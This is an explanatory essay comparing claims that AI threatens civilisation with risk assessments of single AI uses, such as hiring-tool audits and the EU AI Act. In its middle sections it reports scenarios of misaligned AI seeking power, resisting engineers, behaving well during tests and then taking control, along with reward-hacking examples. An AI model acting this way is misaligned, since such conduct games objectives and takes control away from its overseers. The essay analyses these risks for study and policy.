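# AI as a risk to civilisation and AI risk assessed use by use: how the two compare and how legislators have weighed them

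## What the two kinds of risk claim say

People judge the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. Some consider the technology as a whole and ask whether advanced AI could kill everyone, bring down civilisation or permanently take control of the future away from humans. Others consider one system at a time, such as a program that sorts job applications, directs police patrols or reads medical scans, and ask whether it harms the people it is meant for. Both groups use the word "risk", and legislators have had to deal with both kinds of risk, sometimes in a single law.

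Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, judged AI in the first way on 15 July 2017, when he addressed US state governors at a National Governors Association meeting in Rhode Island. Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked him whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Musk thought they would, but he was more worried that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", according to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*. He contrasted it with car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food, which he said harmed some groups of people but never society as a whole. Regulators normally step in after a run of bad events and a public outcry, which he argued would be too late with AI.

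As evidence, Musk told the governors that he had seen the most advanced AI. He also offered a scenario, reported by GeekWire, in which an AI has the goal of maximising the value of a portfolio heavy in defence shares. To raise tensions, it routes a passenger jet over a conflict zone and then sends the combatants an anonymous tip about an enemy aircraft overhead. Musk stressed that he did not think this had ever happened.

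The governors wanted to know what exactly they should regulate. According to KPBS's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Doug Ducey of Arizona, a Republican who had spent much of his time in office cutting rules, objected to regulating "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". Higgins reported in *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement* that Ducey was also unsure what policy makers could do beyond pushing for a slowdown. John Hickenlooper of Colorado, a Democrat, said he had thought more about Musk's warning than about anything else at the meeting, but he too pressed Musk for specifics. Musk replied that the government should set up an agency to first gain insight into the research and then write rules. He pointed to the Federal Aviation Administration as a regulator that nobody would want to abolish.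 But aviation inspectors have aircraft to examine and a long record of aircraft failures, and Musk offered the governors no equivalent for AI.

Officials can check hiring software by inspecting existing tools. Between August 2023 and May 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, audited companies that make AI recruitment tools. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes one company that had gathered profiles from job networking sites and data vendors into a large database, and used a search tool to find candidates in it for recruiters. The company had tested the tool for accuracy but not for bias. An outside organisation had tested it for bias, but only with artificial data. The company also guessed people's gender and ethnicity from their names and profiles, and let recruiters filter whole groups in or out of the results.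 The auditors thought this unlikely to be fair or to have a proper legal basis, and they told the company to test for bias with accurate information.

The auditors needed no theory of where AI is heading to reach that finding. Data protection law already told them what to look for.

### The two claims side by side

A *civilisational-risk claim* is the claim that AI could cause human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A *use-case assessment* is an assessment of the risk of using one AI system for a stated purpose, in a stated setting, on identifiable people. The two differ in at least five ways.

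| | Civilisational-risk claim | Use-case assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Thing assessed | AI as a technology, or its most capable systems | One system in use |
| Harm | Extinction, collapse, permanent loss of control | Unfair rejection, wrongful suspicion, a missed diagnosis |
| Time span | From a few years to centuries ahead, with permanent effects | The present and the working life of the product |
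| Evidence available | Arguments, scenarios, expert judgement, tests of current models | Test results, company records, interviews, complaints |
| Remedy implied | Control over development, up to a pause | Repair, restriction or withdrawal of the system |

In a use-case assessment the setting matters as much as the software. One provider in the ICO's audits had launched its tool without a planned accuracy test and relied on its being "at least better than random". The tool gave only indicative grades in very limited areas, and hiring managers could change them. The auditors warned that the same standard would usually break the law if software made the decisions alone. A favourable verdict on one use is therefore weak evidence about the next, and practice changes. Two years later, the ICO talked to more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired* (2026) and concluded that many of them were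 probably relying on solely automated decisions somewhere in their hiring, with fewer safeguards than the law requires.

Musk's scenario also begins with an ordinary use, managing an investment portfolio. Someone assessing that use would probably check whether the software gave clients sound and fair advice. But the danger in the scenario comes from what the system does outside its stated purpose, which an assessment based on that purpose can easily miss. This is a real limit of the use-by-use method, though the scenario alone is no reason to think such a system is likely.

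The two kinds of claim also rest on different kinds of evidence. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) concedes that most of the danger this century may lie in speculative scenarios to which no rigorous method can assign a precise probability. Humanity has survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, which is some reason to expect it to survive them for another hundred, but it has no such record with new technologies. Bostrom is right to add that a risk is not negligible just because it is hard to quantify, though that difficulty doesn't show that the risk is large either.

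The evidence about a hiring tool is not always good either. Several providers tested for bias using guesses at candidates' ethnicity, in categories as broad as "white", "black" and "Asian", and generally could not show that the guesses were reliable enough for the purpose. A provider can fix this by asking candidates directly in an optional survey and running the test again, but no survey can show whether a system that does not yet exist would escape human control.

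As for remedies, the ICO's auditors made 296 recommendations, each tailored to a tool and its maker, and the companies rejected none of them. Musk wanted regulators to be able to tell every AI company to pause until the regulators were convinced it was safe to continue. He argued that a company that slowed down alone would have to explain to its shareholders why its rivals had not. Such a remedy has to bind the whole industry, including companies whose products have harmed nobody so far.

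### Extinction, collapse, loss of control and catastrophe

Claims of civilisational risk involve different kinds of harm, and speakers often slide from one to another. Musk's address covered lost jobs, a war and the end of civilisation within a few minutes.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. This definition follows Bostrom, who places risks on a grid by scope, from a single person to almost all future generations, and by severity, from barely noticeable through endurable to crushing. Existential risks are crushing and reach almost all future generations. A tool that unfairly rejects one applicant belongs near the opposite corner, and if many employers use the tool, its scope widens to a whole group of people. Both kinds of risk fit on the grid, but it leaves out probability, which Bostrom treats as a third variable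 and which is needed to decide what to work on first.

*Extinction* is the simplest case, in which nobody is left. In a *collapse*, people survive but lose much of their technology and economic capacity. A collapse counts as existential only if it is permanent, and Bostrom notes that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why survivors would not rebuild. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence level, after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges.

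*Loss of control* means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. It can be brief and local, but a civilisational-risk claim concerns only permanent loss of control. This usually involves *superintelligence*, AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks, though bills define the word in different ways. The philosophers' definitions do not clearly cover this case, because Bostrom and Greaves want to protect intelligent life that began on Earth, whatever its species. Greaves points out that the replacement of humans by other intelligent, sentient beings need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. That is unlikely to reassure many legislators, so a civilisational-risk claim counts permanent loss of *human* control as a harm in its own right.

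A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large harm short of extinction. The war in Musk's scenario would be a catastrophe, but probably not an existential one. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom classed even a world war with conventional weapons as "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover.

How much this boundary matters depends on a value judgement. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first might still have a very long history ahead of them. Someone who shares his view will treat extinction as a separate category. Greaves notes that extinction is much less clearly bad under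 some other theories, including those that judge an outcome by its effects on particular people rather than by the total welfare of everyone who ever lives.

Permanence can be confirmed only in hindsight. Greaves notes that after an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover of the world, an observer could not know for certain that it was permanent. Deaths and financial losses can be counted straight away, which may be part of why several laws define catastrophic risk by a number of deaths or a sum of damage.

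### General-purpose and frontier models

Separating a technology from its use is harder when one piece of software has thousands of uses. A *general-purpose model* is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and that companies can build into many products. The same model might draft a job advert, summarise a patient's notes and write computer code. An official can assess a hiring product built on that model, but cannot list in advance everything people will do with the model itself. The ICO excluded tools that use generative AI (AI that produces text or images, as chatbots do) from its 2024 audits, although it knew that recruiters were increasingly using such models.

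A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. That group changes with every new generation, so laws usually identify frontier models by measures that are easier to apply, namely the computation used in training, the model's cost or the developer's revenue. None of these measures danger. A *capability threshold* comes closer, since it is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Whether an ability is worth worrying about depends partly on *marginal risk*, the risk that an AI system adds to what people could already do without it, which is small if the model only repeats information found in any library.

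EU law uses two terms that are easy to misread. A *high-risk system* is subject to extra duties because of what it is used for, and it need not threaten anyone beyond the people it is used on. *Systemic risk* means large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

Frontier models are a partial answer to Ducey's question, because a legislator worried about AI's risk to civilisation can now point to particular models and companies and ask for tests. That still leaves open how well a test of today's model supports a claim about its successors.

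### The Statement on AI Risk

The best-known claim about AI's risk to civilisation is a signed, one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a priority worldwide, as should dealing with pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories on the first day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed the heads of three leading AI companies among them: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. Other signatories included professors from Chinese universities, scholars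 of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and at least one serving legislator, the US congressman Ted Lieu. The leaders of Meta did not sign.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* gives no probability or date for extinction, does not explain how it would happen and proposes no policy. This was at least partly deliberate. In the preamble, the organisers explain that they wanted a succinct text to open up discussion and publicise how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. Because the statement is so brief, people who might agree on little else could sign it, such as someone who puts the chance of extinction this century at one in a hundred and someone who expects it within a decade.

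For the same reason, the list of names supports less than its publishers claimed. They wrote that the coalition was "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems, but the list shows only that many well-informed people regard it as one. Their judgement is some evidence, but the arguments behind it have to be examined separately, and some of the signatories were running the companies that build the technology. In the press release, the publishers also called for action on the harms that AI already causes. Critics say that talk of extinction distracts from those harms.

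### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

Writers on AI often call civilisational risks "long-term" and the risks of particular uses "near-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that this pair of words merges four separate differences in what researchers choose to study:

- **Capabilities:** today's systems, or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** immediate effects on society, or effects much further in the future.
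- **Certainty:** problems that people understand fairly well, or speculative ones.
- **Extremity:** harms of every size, or mainly the very largest.

Each of these distinctions is a matter of degree, and an author can switch between them without noticing. In a 2017 career guide, for example, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by timing, as those society is grappling with today, but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only or mostly once AI is much more advanced.

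The two labels obscure some problems. Present-day hiring software could entrench inequality for generations, which would be a long-term impact of a current capability. A person who expects uncontrollable AI within five years is making a civilisational-risk claim about the near term.

The labels also lead people to answer arguments nobody made. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, openly questioned the feasibility when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation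 on Mars. Other disputes are about how fast AI will progress, or whether people alive today have a stronger claim to help than people who will live later.

Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that the four dimensions are connected. Studying the largest harms may mean accepting more speculation, and they suggest that this tension is perhaps a central cause of the split between the two research communities. So the rough contrast between Musk's claim and the ICO's audits still holds despite their criticism, but time is only one part of it. Ducey's complaint that he did not know what he would be regulating was about certainty. In the remarks that reporters recorded, he did not argue that the danger was unreal or far away.

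## How the case for a civilisational risk is argued

The Statement on AI Risk and Musk's story about an investment portfolio gave the public little reason to expect a catastrophe. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith examined whether there is good reason to expect one in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote for Open Philanthropy. The US grant-maker was deciding how much priority to give AI among the causes it funds. Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, so that readers who reject the conclusion can find the premise they dispute.

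Carlsmith notes that humans control their surroundings more than any other species does, largely because of how they think, and concludes that building agents that think much better than humans is "playing with fire". Some writers make the same point with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a cleverer species. Carlsmith finds that comparison suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, and they did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas developers shape the systems they build. He worries that an AI system with a goal might actively oppose the people trying to contain it, unlike nuclear waste, which is hard to clean up but does not try to evade anyone.

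### The six premises

The argument covers the period up to 2070 and concerns what Carlsmith calls *APS systems*, meaning AI with advanced capabilities, planning and strategic awareness. Such a system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It makes plans and carries them out, and it understands how having more power over people would affect those plans. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, makes plans but lacks strategic awareness because it has no model of anything beyond the board. Carlsmith estimated a 65 per cent chance that APS systems would be possible and affordable to build by 2070.

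If they were, he thought it 80 per cent likely that there would be strong incentives to build them, because so many of the tasks people want to automate seem to need planning. His main doubt was that collections of specialised tools might do the same work without planning, much as translation software translates without it.

Another part of the argument is that a system's goals are hard to get right. A system is *misaligned* if it does things its designers did not intend because of a problem with its objectives. Developers reward a system for behaviour they can measure, but it may learn to do something else. Thorstad (2026) collects examples in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. One program earned rewards for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but in places with plenty of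 keys it collected them and ignored the chests.

Carlsmith's premise is that it would be much harder to build a system that avoids unintended power-seeking than one that seeks power in unintended ways but still looks good enough to release. He put the probability of this at only 40 per cent, reasoning that a system's goals only have to hold up in the situations it actually meets, and that testing should expose many failures before release. Testing would be less useful if the system recognised that it was being tested. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), whose claims closely follow Carlsmith's, includes the precondition that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

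Carlsmith estimated that if companies released misaligned systems, there would be a 65 per cent chance that some of them would seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He expected smaller failures to come first and give people some warning.

Carlsmith put the chance at 40 per cent that, once AI had caused a trillion dollars of damage, people would fail to stop the problem before it ended human control. After serious incidents he expected recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. Nuclear accidents had helped turn countries such as the United States away from nuclear power, and humanity had so far refrained from cloning people. But correction could fail if capabilities rose too fast for anyone to learn from mistakes, or if cautious developers lost out to reckless ones. Misaligned systems might also behave well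 for years, until open resistance was worth the risk.

Carlsmith was 95 per cent confident that a permanent and unintended loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, though he admitted that he had not thought much about this premise. He allowed that the AI systems might conceivably create a good future themselves. He also left open whether humans should one day choose to share power with AI, but he wanted them to have that choice.

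### Multiplying the probabilities

| Premise, assuming all the rows above it | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build | 40% | 21% |
| Some released systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
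| Humanity permanently loses power to them | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each figure is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so Carlsmith can multiply them to get about 5 per cent (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051).

Halving any one figure halves the result, so someone who puts the chance of failed correction at 20 per cent instead of 40 gets 2.6 per cent. Small disagreements also compound. Raising the first five figures to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent doubles the result to about 10 per cent.

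Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. In late 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a "double-digit" probability that AI would destroy the entire future of the human species. That figure has no end date and covers more than his six premises, so it is not a straightforward update of the earlier one.

These numbers are all estimates. When Carlsmith put in low and high probabilities for each premise, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. He also warned that the people he discussed the subject with most were already worried about it. The AI researcher Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he had assigned his own probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 per cent, which he later raised to about 4. But Carlsmith thanks Shah for input on earlier stages of the report, so the two estimates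 are not fully independent.

Other readers thought the format made the answer too low. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* says that listing things that must all go wrong may bias people towards low estimates, and suggests asking instead how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A commenter on the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* noted that 5 per cent means 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, and thought this far too confident.

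Carlsmith accepted that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so an argument with more premises tends to end up with a lower overall probability. He rewrote the argument with three premises, which he gave probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is a weak check, because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

### Power as a means to other goals

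Those who expect misaligned systems to seek power rely on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same few things. Bostrom's list includes staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources, none of which requires malice. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, wrongly supplies only one of two towns. People may suffer badly, but engineers can fix the fault. The system becomes far more dangerous if it hacks into other computers to do its job better, or resists the engineers.

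OpenAI observed something similar in a small-scale experiment. It trained two teams of simulated players to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps, and rewarded them only for hiding or finding. The hiders nevertheless learned to take the ramps and lock them away before the seekers could use them. Carlsmith notes that the simulated world was very simple and that OpenAI was not trying to discourage such behaviour.

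Alexander Turner and colleagues turned the idea into a theorem in 2021, which Thorstad explains and then criticises. They define the power of a state as how well an agent can expect to do from there, given uncertainty about what it will find rewarding:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state and R(s) is the reward for being in it. V* is the value of the best plan available, γ is the weight the agent gives to the future, and E is an average over the possible rewards. Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer, under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. An agent that is shut down cannot reach any other state, so shutdown has very little power.

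In a toy example of this counting, an agent can either shut down or enter a room with two spots and stay in whichever it prefers. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two spots. Shutdown gets the top reward in two of them, so a patient agent avoids it in the other four.

Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, so what it would do if those rewards were shuffled is a poor guide to its behaviour. He also shows that the theorem can be made to favour harmless behaviour. If shutdown is replaced with a large enough network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep, most shuffles favour counting sheep. Either developers can remove the danger by adding such states, or counting shuffles never showed much about what real systems would do.

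His broader objection is that agents do not pursue everything useful to them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. For the argument to succeed, AI systems must want power so badly that they would accept humanity's permanent disempowerment to get it. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

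Carlsmith anticipated part of this. He writes that few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People hold back partly because they have roughly the same abilities as everyone else, and a far more capable system would lack that check. GPT-4o's answer is also weak evidence of how it would act, since a system can describe the right choice and then make a different one. But Thorstad is right that the argument depends on how much power a system would seek and how much it would harm others to get it. Carlsmith named instrumental convergence as one of the places where his abstractions were most likely to mislead. Someone who agrees with Thorstad might halve the figures for both alignment and power-seeking, which brings the total down to about 1.3 per cent.

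### Deliberate misuse

Carlsmith's estimate leaves out catastrophes in which AI does what a malicious person wants. These can happen without misaligned goals, but they require people who want to do enormous harm, an AI system that gives them an ability they lack, and defences that fail.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, lists cyberattacks, armed drones and automated deception among the possible misuses of AI. She also cites researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, who investigated whether machine learning could help design compounds similar to the nerve agent VX. In her view, combining machine learning models with specialist knowledge can substantially lower the technical barriers to making weapons. But the researchers already had that knowledge, so their work is limited evidence of how much AI adds to the risk from people without it.

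Most attacks of this kind would be catastrophic but not existential, because survivors could recover. Political misuse could more plausibly be permanent, because a small group might use AI to seize a government and then watch everyone closely enough to prevent any revolt. Carlsmith's former team at Open Philanthropy worked on the risk of such coups, and he counts AI-powered authoritarianism among the threats he cares about.

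### Decisive and accumulative risk

A takeover by machines or by a dictator would be a recognisable turning point. Kasirzadeh calls the usual view of existential risk *decisive*, because it involves an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. She contrasts this with an *accumulative* view, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger, perhaps a modest one, causes irreversible collapse. Similarly, each emission of greenhouse gases seems minor, but together they change the climate.

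She explains how this could happen using systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance begins in one place, spreads through the connections and grows as it sets off others. In one of her examples, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, until democratic institutions weaken. Once a system passes a certain threshold, a small disturbance can change the whole system.

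Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls MISTER, for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. In it, fake videos and tailored propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the promised new jobs have not appeared in large numbers. AI systems handle their own maintenance. Human control has shrunk because people handed over one task after another, with no takeover by machines.

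On this view, ordinary harms contribute to the risk to civilisation. A hiring tool that unfairly rejects an applicant harms that person, and it may also slightly increase inequality and distrust of institutions. Someone assessing that one tool could reasonably ignore the wider effect, so somebody would have to look across many tools and sectors to see the total. If this view is right, even a legislator who cared only about the survival of civilisation would have a reason to support rules on AI in hiring or policing.

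Kasirzadeh does not claim that every social harm has existential implications. The main weakness of the accumulative view is that she does not try to say where the critical thresholds lie. Without them, it is hard to tell a growing danger to civilisation from separate problems that institutions are managing to absorb. MISTER is a thought experiment, and Bostrom would also require a reason why survivors would not rebuild.

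### Slow adoption and control at the point of use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the picture of AI behind many of these arguments. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies despite their transformative effect on society. In a passage that the Berkman Klein Center quotes, they object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species". Carlsmith uses almost the same image with approval in his *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where he describes AI developers as learning to build "something akin to a second advanced species".

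Narayanan and Kapoor treat the invention of AI methods, the making of products and the spread of those products through society as separate stages. In Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, language models are the invention, an AI code editor is a product built on them, and individuals making simple apps are early adopters. According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators limit the pace.

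This slowness helps people keep control. A hospital that buys an AI system can decide which records it may read and which decisions a doctor must approve, however capable the model is. The objection is therefore strongest against the premises about large-scale damage and failed correction. A system cannot easily wreck infrastructure that nobody has connected it to, and slow adoption gives people years to repair mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. This is less of a problem for Carlsmith's argument, because his APS systems only have to outperform people at some of the tasks that bring power.

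However, caution among institutions offers limited protection against misuse, because criminals can use AI before institutions adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience* as the overall approach to catastrophic risks, which means preparing society to withstand shocks and recover from them. AI companies can also use their own systems immediately. In the fastest scenarios that Carlsmith considers, AI increasingly automates AI research, which could happen before most of the economy has adopted AI. Accumulative risk builds up through gradual adoption.

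*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to the essay, suggests that the essay may be popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if so, that does not make its argument wrong. Carlsmith, too, wrote in 2025 that he hoped AI would prove more "normal", at least in the near term.

According to a course page at Aalborg University, Denmark can rely more on adapting its existing rules if AI is a normal technology, but may need new institutions if AI is exceptional. A reviewer at the legal site Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against the harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

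### Physical limits

Four AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, responded to the Statement on AI Risk by asking how a rogue superintelligence would kill everyone. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and their colleagues argue that one species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by changing the environment, and that none of these applies to current AI. They reason that because people supply AI with electricity, chips and cables, a system that killed them would soon stop working. A superintelligence, in their view, would presumably understand this and want to keep humanity alive.

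AI would stop depending on people only if machines took over mining, shipping, chip-making and the building of power stations. Richards and colleagues expect this to take a long time, because robotics is developing much more slowly than software, and they argue that people could intervene at each major step. They concede that a superintelligence might decide humans were superfluous once the economy was fully automated. They also accept that AI could kill millions of people without being superintelligent, for example if a government built flawed software into its nuclear weapons.

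An AI system might get around these limits by persuading people to build what it needs. Richards and colleagues propose teaching people about AI and developing tools against manipulation, as companies already do against phishing emails. These measures may work against today's human scammers, but they are a weak defence against a system far more persuasive than any of them.

The physical argument is also stronger against extinction than against loss of control. A system that still needed human labour would have a reason to keep people alive, but it might be able to direct that labour, and Carlsmith's argument requires only that people permanently lose power. Checkpoints are useful only if developers stop at them. Carlsmith was pessimistic about international coordination and expected the less responsible developers to put pressure on everyone else.

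### What progress by 2026 changes

AI companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so Carlsmith's doubts about feasibility and incentives look weaker than they did in 2021. If both of those premises were certain, his estimate would be the product of the other four, 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.099, or just under 10 per cent. More capable AI alone can therefore roughly double his original estimate, but a further increase would require a higher probability for at least one of the later premises.

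Faster progress might well change them. Carlsmith noted in 2021 that 50 years was a long time to learn how to align APS systems. Researchers will have much less time if those systems arrive decades before 2070. By late 2025 he believed that no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

Better models do not by themselves refute the argument from slow adoption. Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products, and that testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful. Better models also have not removed the physical dependence that Richards and colleagues describe, because AI still relies on people to mine its metals, build its chip factories and keep its power stations running.

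## How the risk of a particular use is assessed

Someone who assesses a particular use of AI usually has a working product, or at least a design, to examine, whereas Carlsmith had to estimate how machines that did not yet exist would behave. The assessor usually follows a procedure much like the one engineers use for other products. They describe the system and its purpose, identify the people it affects, list the ways it could harm them, and rate how likely and severe each harm is. After adding controls, they judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, then monitor the system and repeat the assessment when something changes.

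Official instruments divide this work differently. The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its duties for high-risk systems will not start until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete when they automate administrative decisions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework groups the work into four functions: Govern (assign responsibility), Map (understand the system and its setting), Measure (test it) and Manage (decide what to do about the risks).

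| Step | EU AI Act | NIST framework | Canada's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the system and its purpose | Article 6 and Annex III | Map | Questions on the project, system, algorithm and decision |
| Identify the people affected | Article 27 | Map | Questions on impact |
| List the harms | Articles 9 and 27 | Map | Questions on impact and data |
| Rate likelihood and severity | Article 9, with no set scale | Map and Measure, with no set scale | Points, converted into Levels I to IV |
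| Add controls | Article 9 | Manage | Questions on safeguards, plus duties for each level |
| Judge the remaining risk | Article 9; the provider decides | Manage; the organisation sets its own tolerance | No pass mark |
| Monitor and repeat | Articles 9 and 27 | Measure and Manage | Second assessment before launch, then scheduled reviews |

### Purpose and people

Assessors begin with the system's purpose. The AI Act relies on the *intended purpose*, the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

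A system can be high-risk under Article 6 for either of two reasons. The first is that it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an independent safety check under EU law, as many medical devices do. The second is that its use is listed in Annex III. The compliance guide *High-Risk AI (Annex III)* lists the annex's eight areas as biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice.

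Providers can claim an exception for an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A tool that puts CVs into a standard layout would probably qualify, but one that ranks applicants by predicted performance would not, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, because human oversight is one of the duties that apply once a system is classified as high-risk. The provider decides whether the exception applies. If it claims the exception, it must document its reasons before release, register the system and show the documents to the authorities on request.

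Article 27 requires some deployers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that use them, to write a *fundamental rights impact assessment*. They must describe how, for how long and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect and what harm those groups might suffer. They must also explain who will oversee the system and how people can complain. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not usually cover a private company that buys a hiring tool, even though hiring is on the high-risk list.

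Deployers also do not have to consult the people affected. Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, reports that critics have faulted the final text for not requiring meaningful engagement with them. Since the 2026 amendments, deployers may also reuse relevant parts of an existing data protection assessment. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi warns that this could become a shortcut that narrows the assessment to data protection. An employer might then check that it stores applicants' details securely but not whether older applicants get interviews.

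### Likelihood and severity

Assessors often rate harms on a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) use one to compare very different AI risks. They rate extinction through runaway AI as unlikely but very high in impact, and bias and discrimination as extremely likely but lower in potential impact. They offer these ratings only as an illustration and accept that proper analysis could change them.

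On a grid of likelihood and severity, an assessor of a hiring tool might rate "ranks qualified women below less qualified men" as likely and serious, and "fails to open an unusual file format" as likely but minor. The grid shows which problem to fix first. It is also easy to misuse, because one assessor may use "likely" to mean a 10 per cent chance and another a 60 per cent chance, and the grid does not record how good the evidence was.

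Under Article 9, providers must estimate and evaluate the risks from the intended use and from any misuse they can reasonably foresee, but they choose their own scale. NIST's framework gives organisations the same freedom, whereas Canada uses a points system.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions on risk, worth up to 169 points. Up to 55 of these points come from questions about data and up to 52 from questions about impact, such as whether officials can reverse a decision and how long its effects last. Another 41 questions, on consultation and safeguards, are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of those points deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. The result, as a share of 169, sets the impact level: up to 25 per cent is Level I, up to 50 is Level II, up to 75 is Level III, and anything higher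 is Level IV.

A system with 90 risk points scores 53 per cent, which is Level III. If the department has 62 safeguard points, a 15 per cent deduction lowers the total to 76.5 points, or 45 per cent, and the system drops to Level II. With 61 safeguard points, it would get no deduction.

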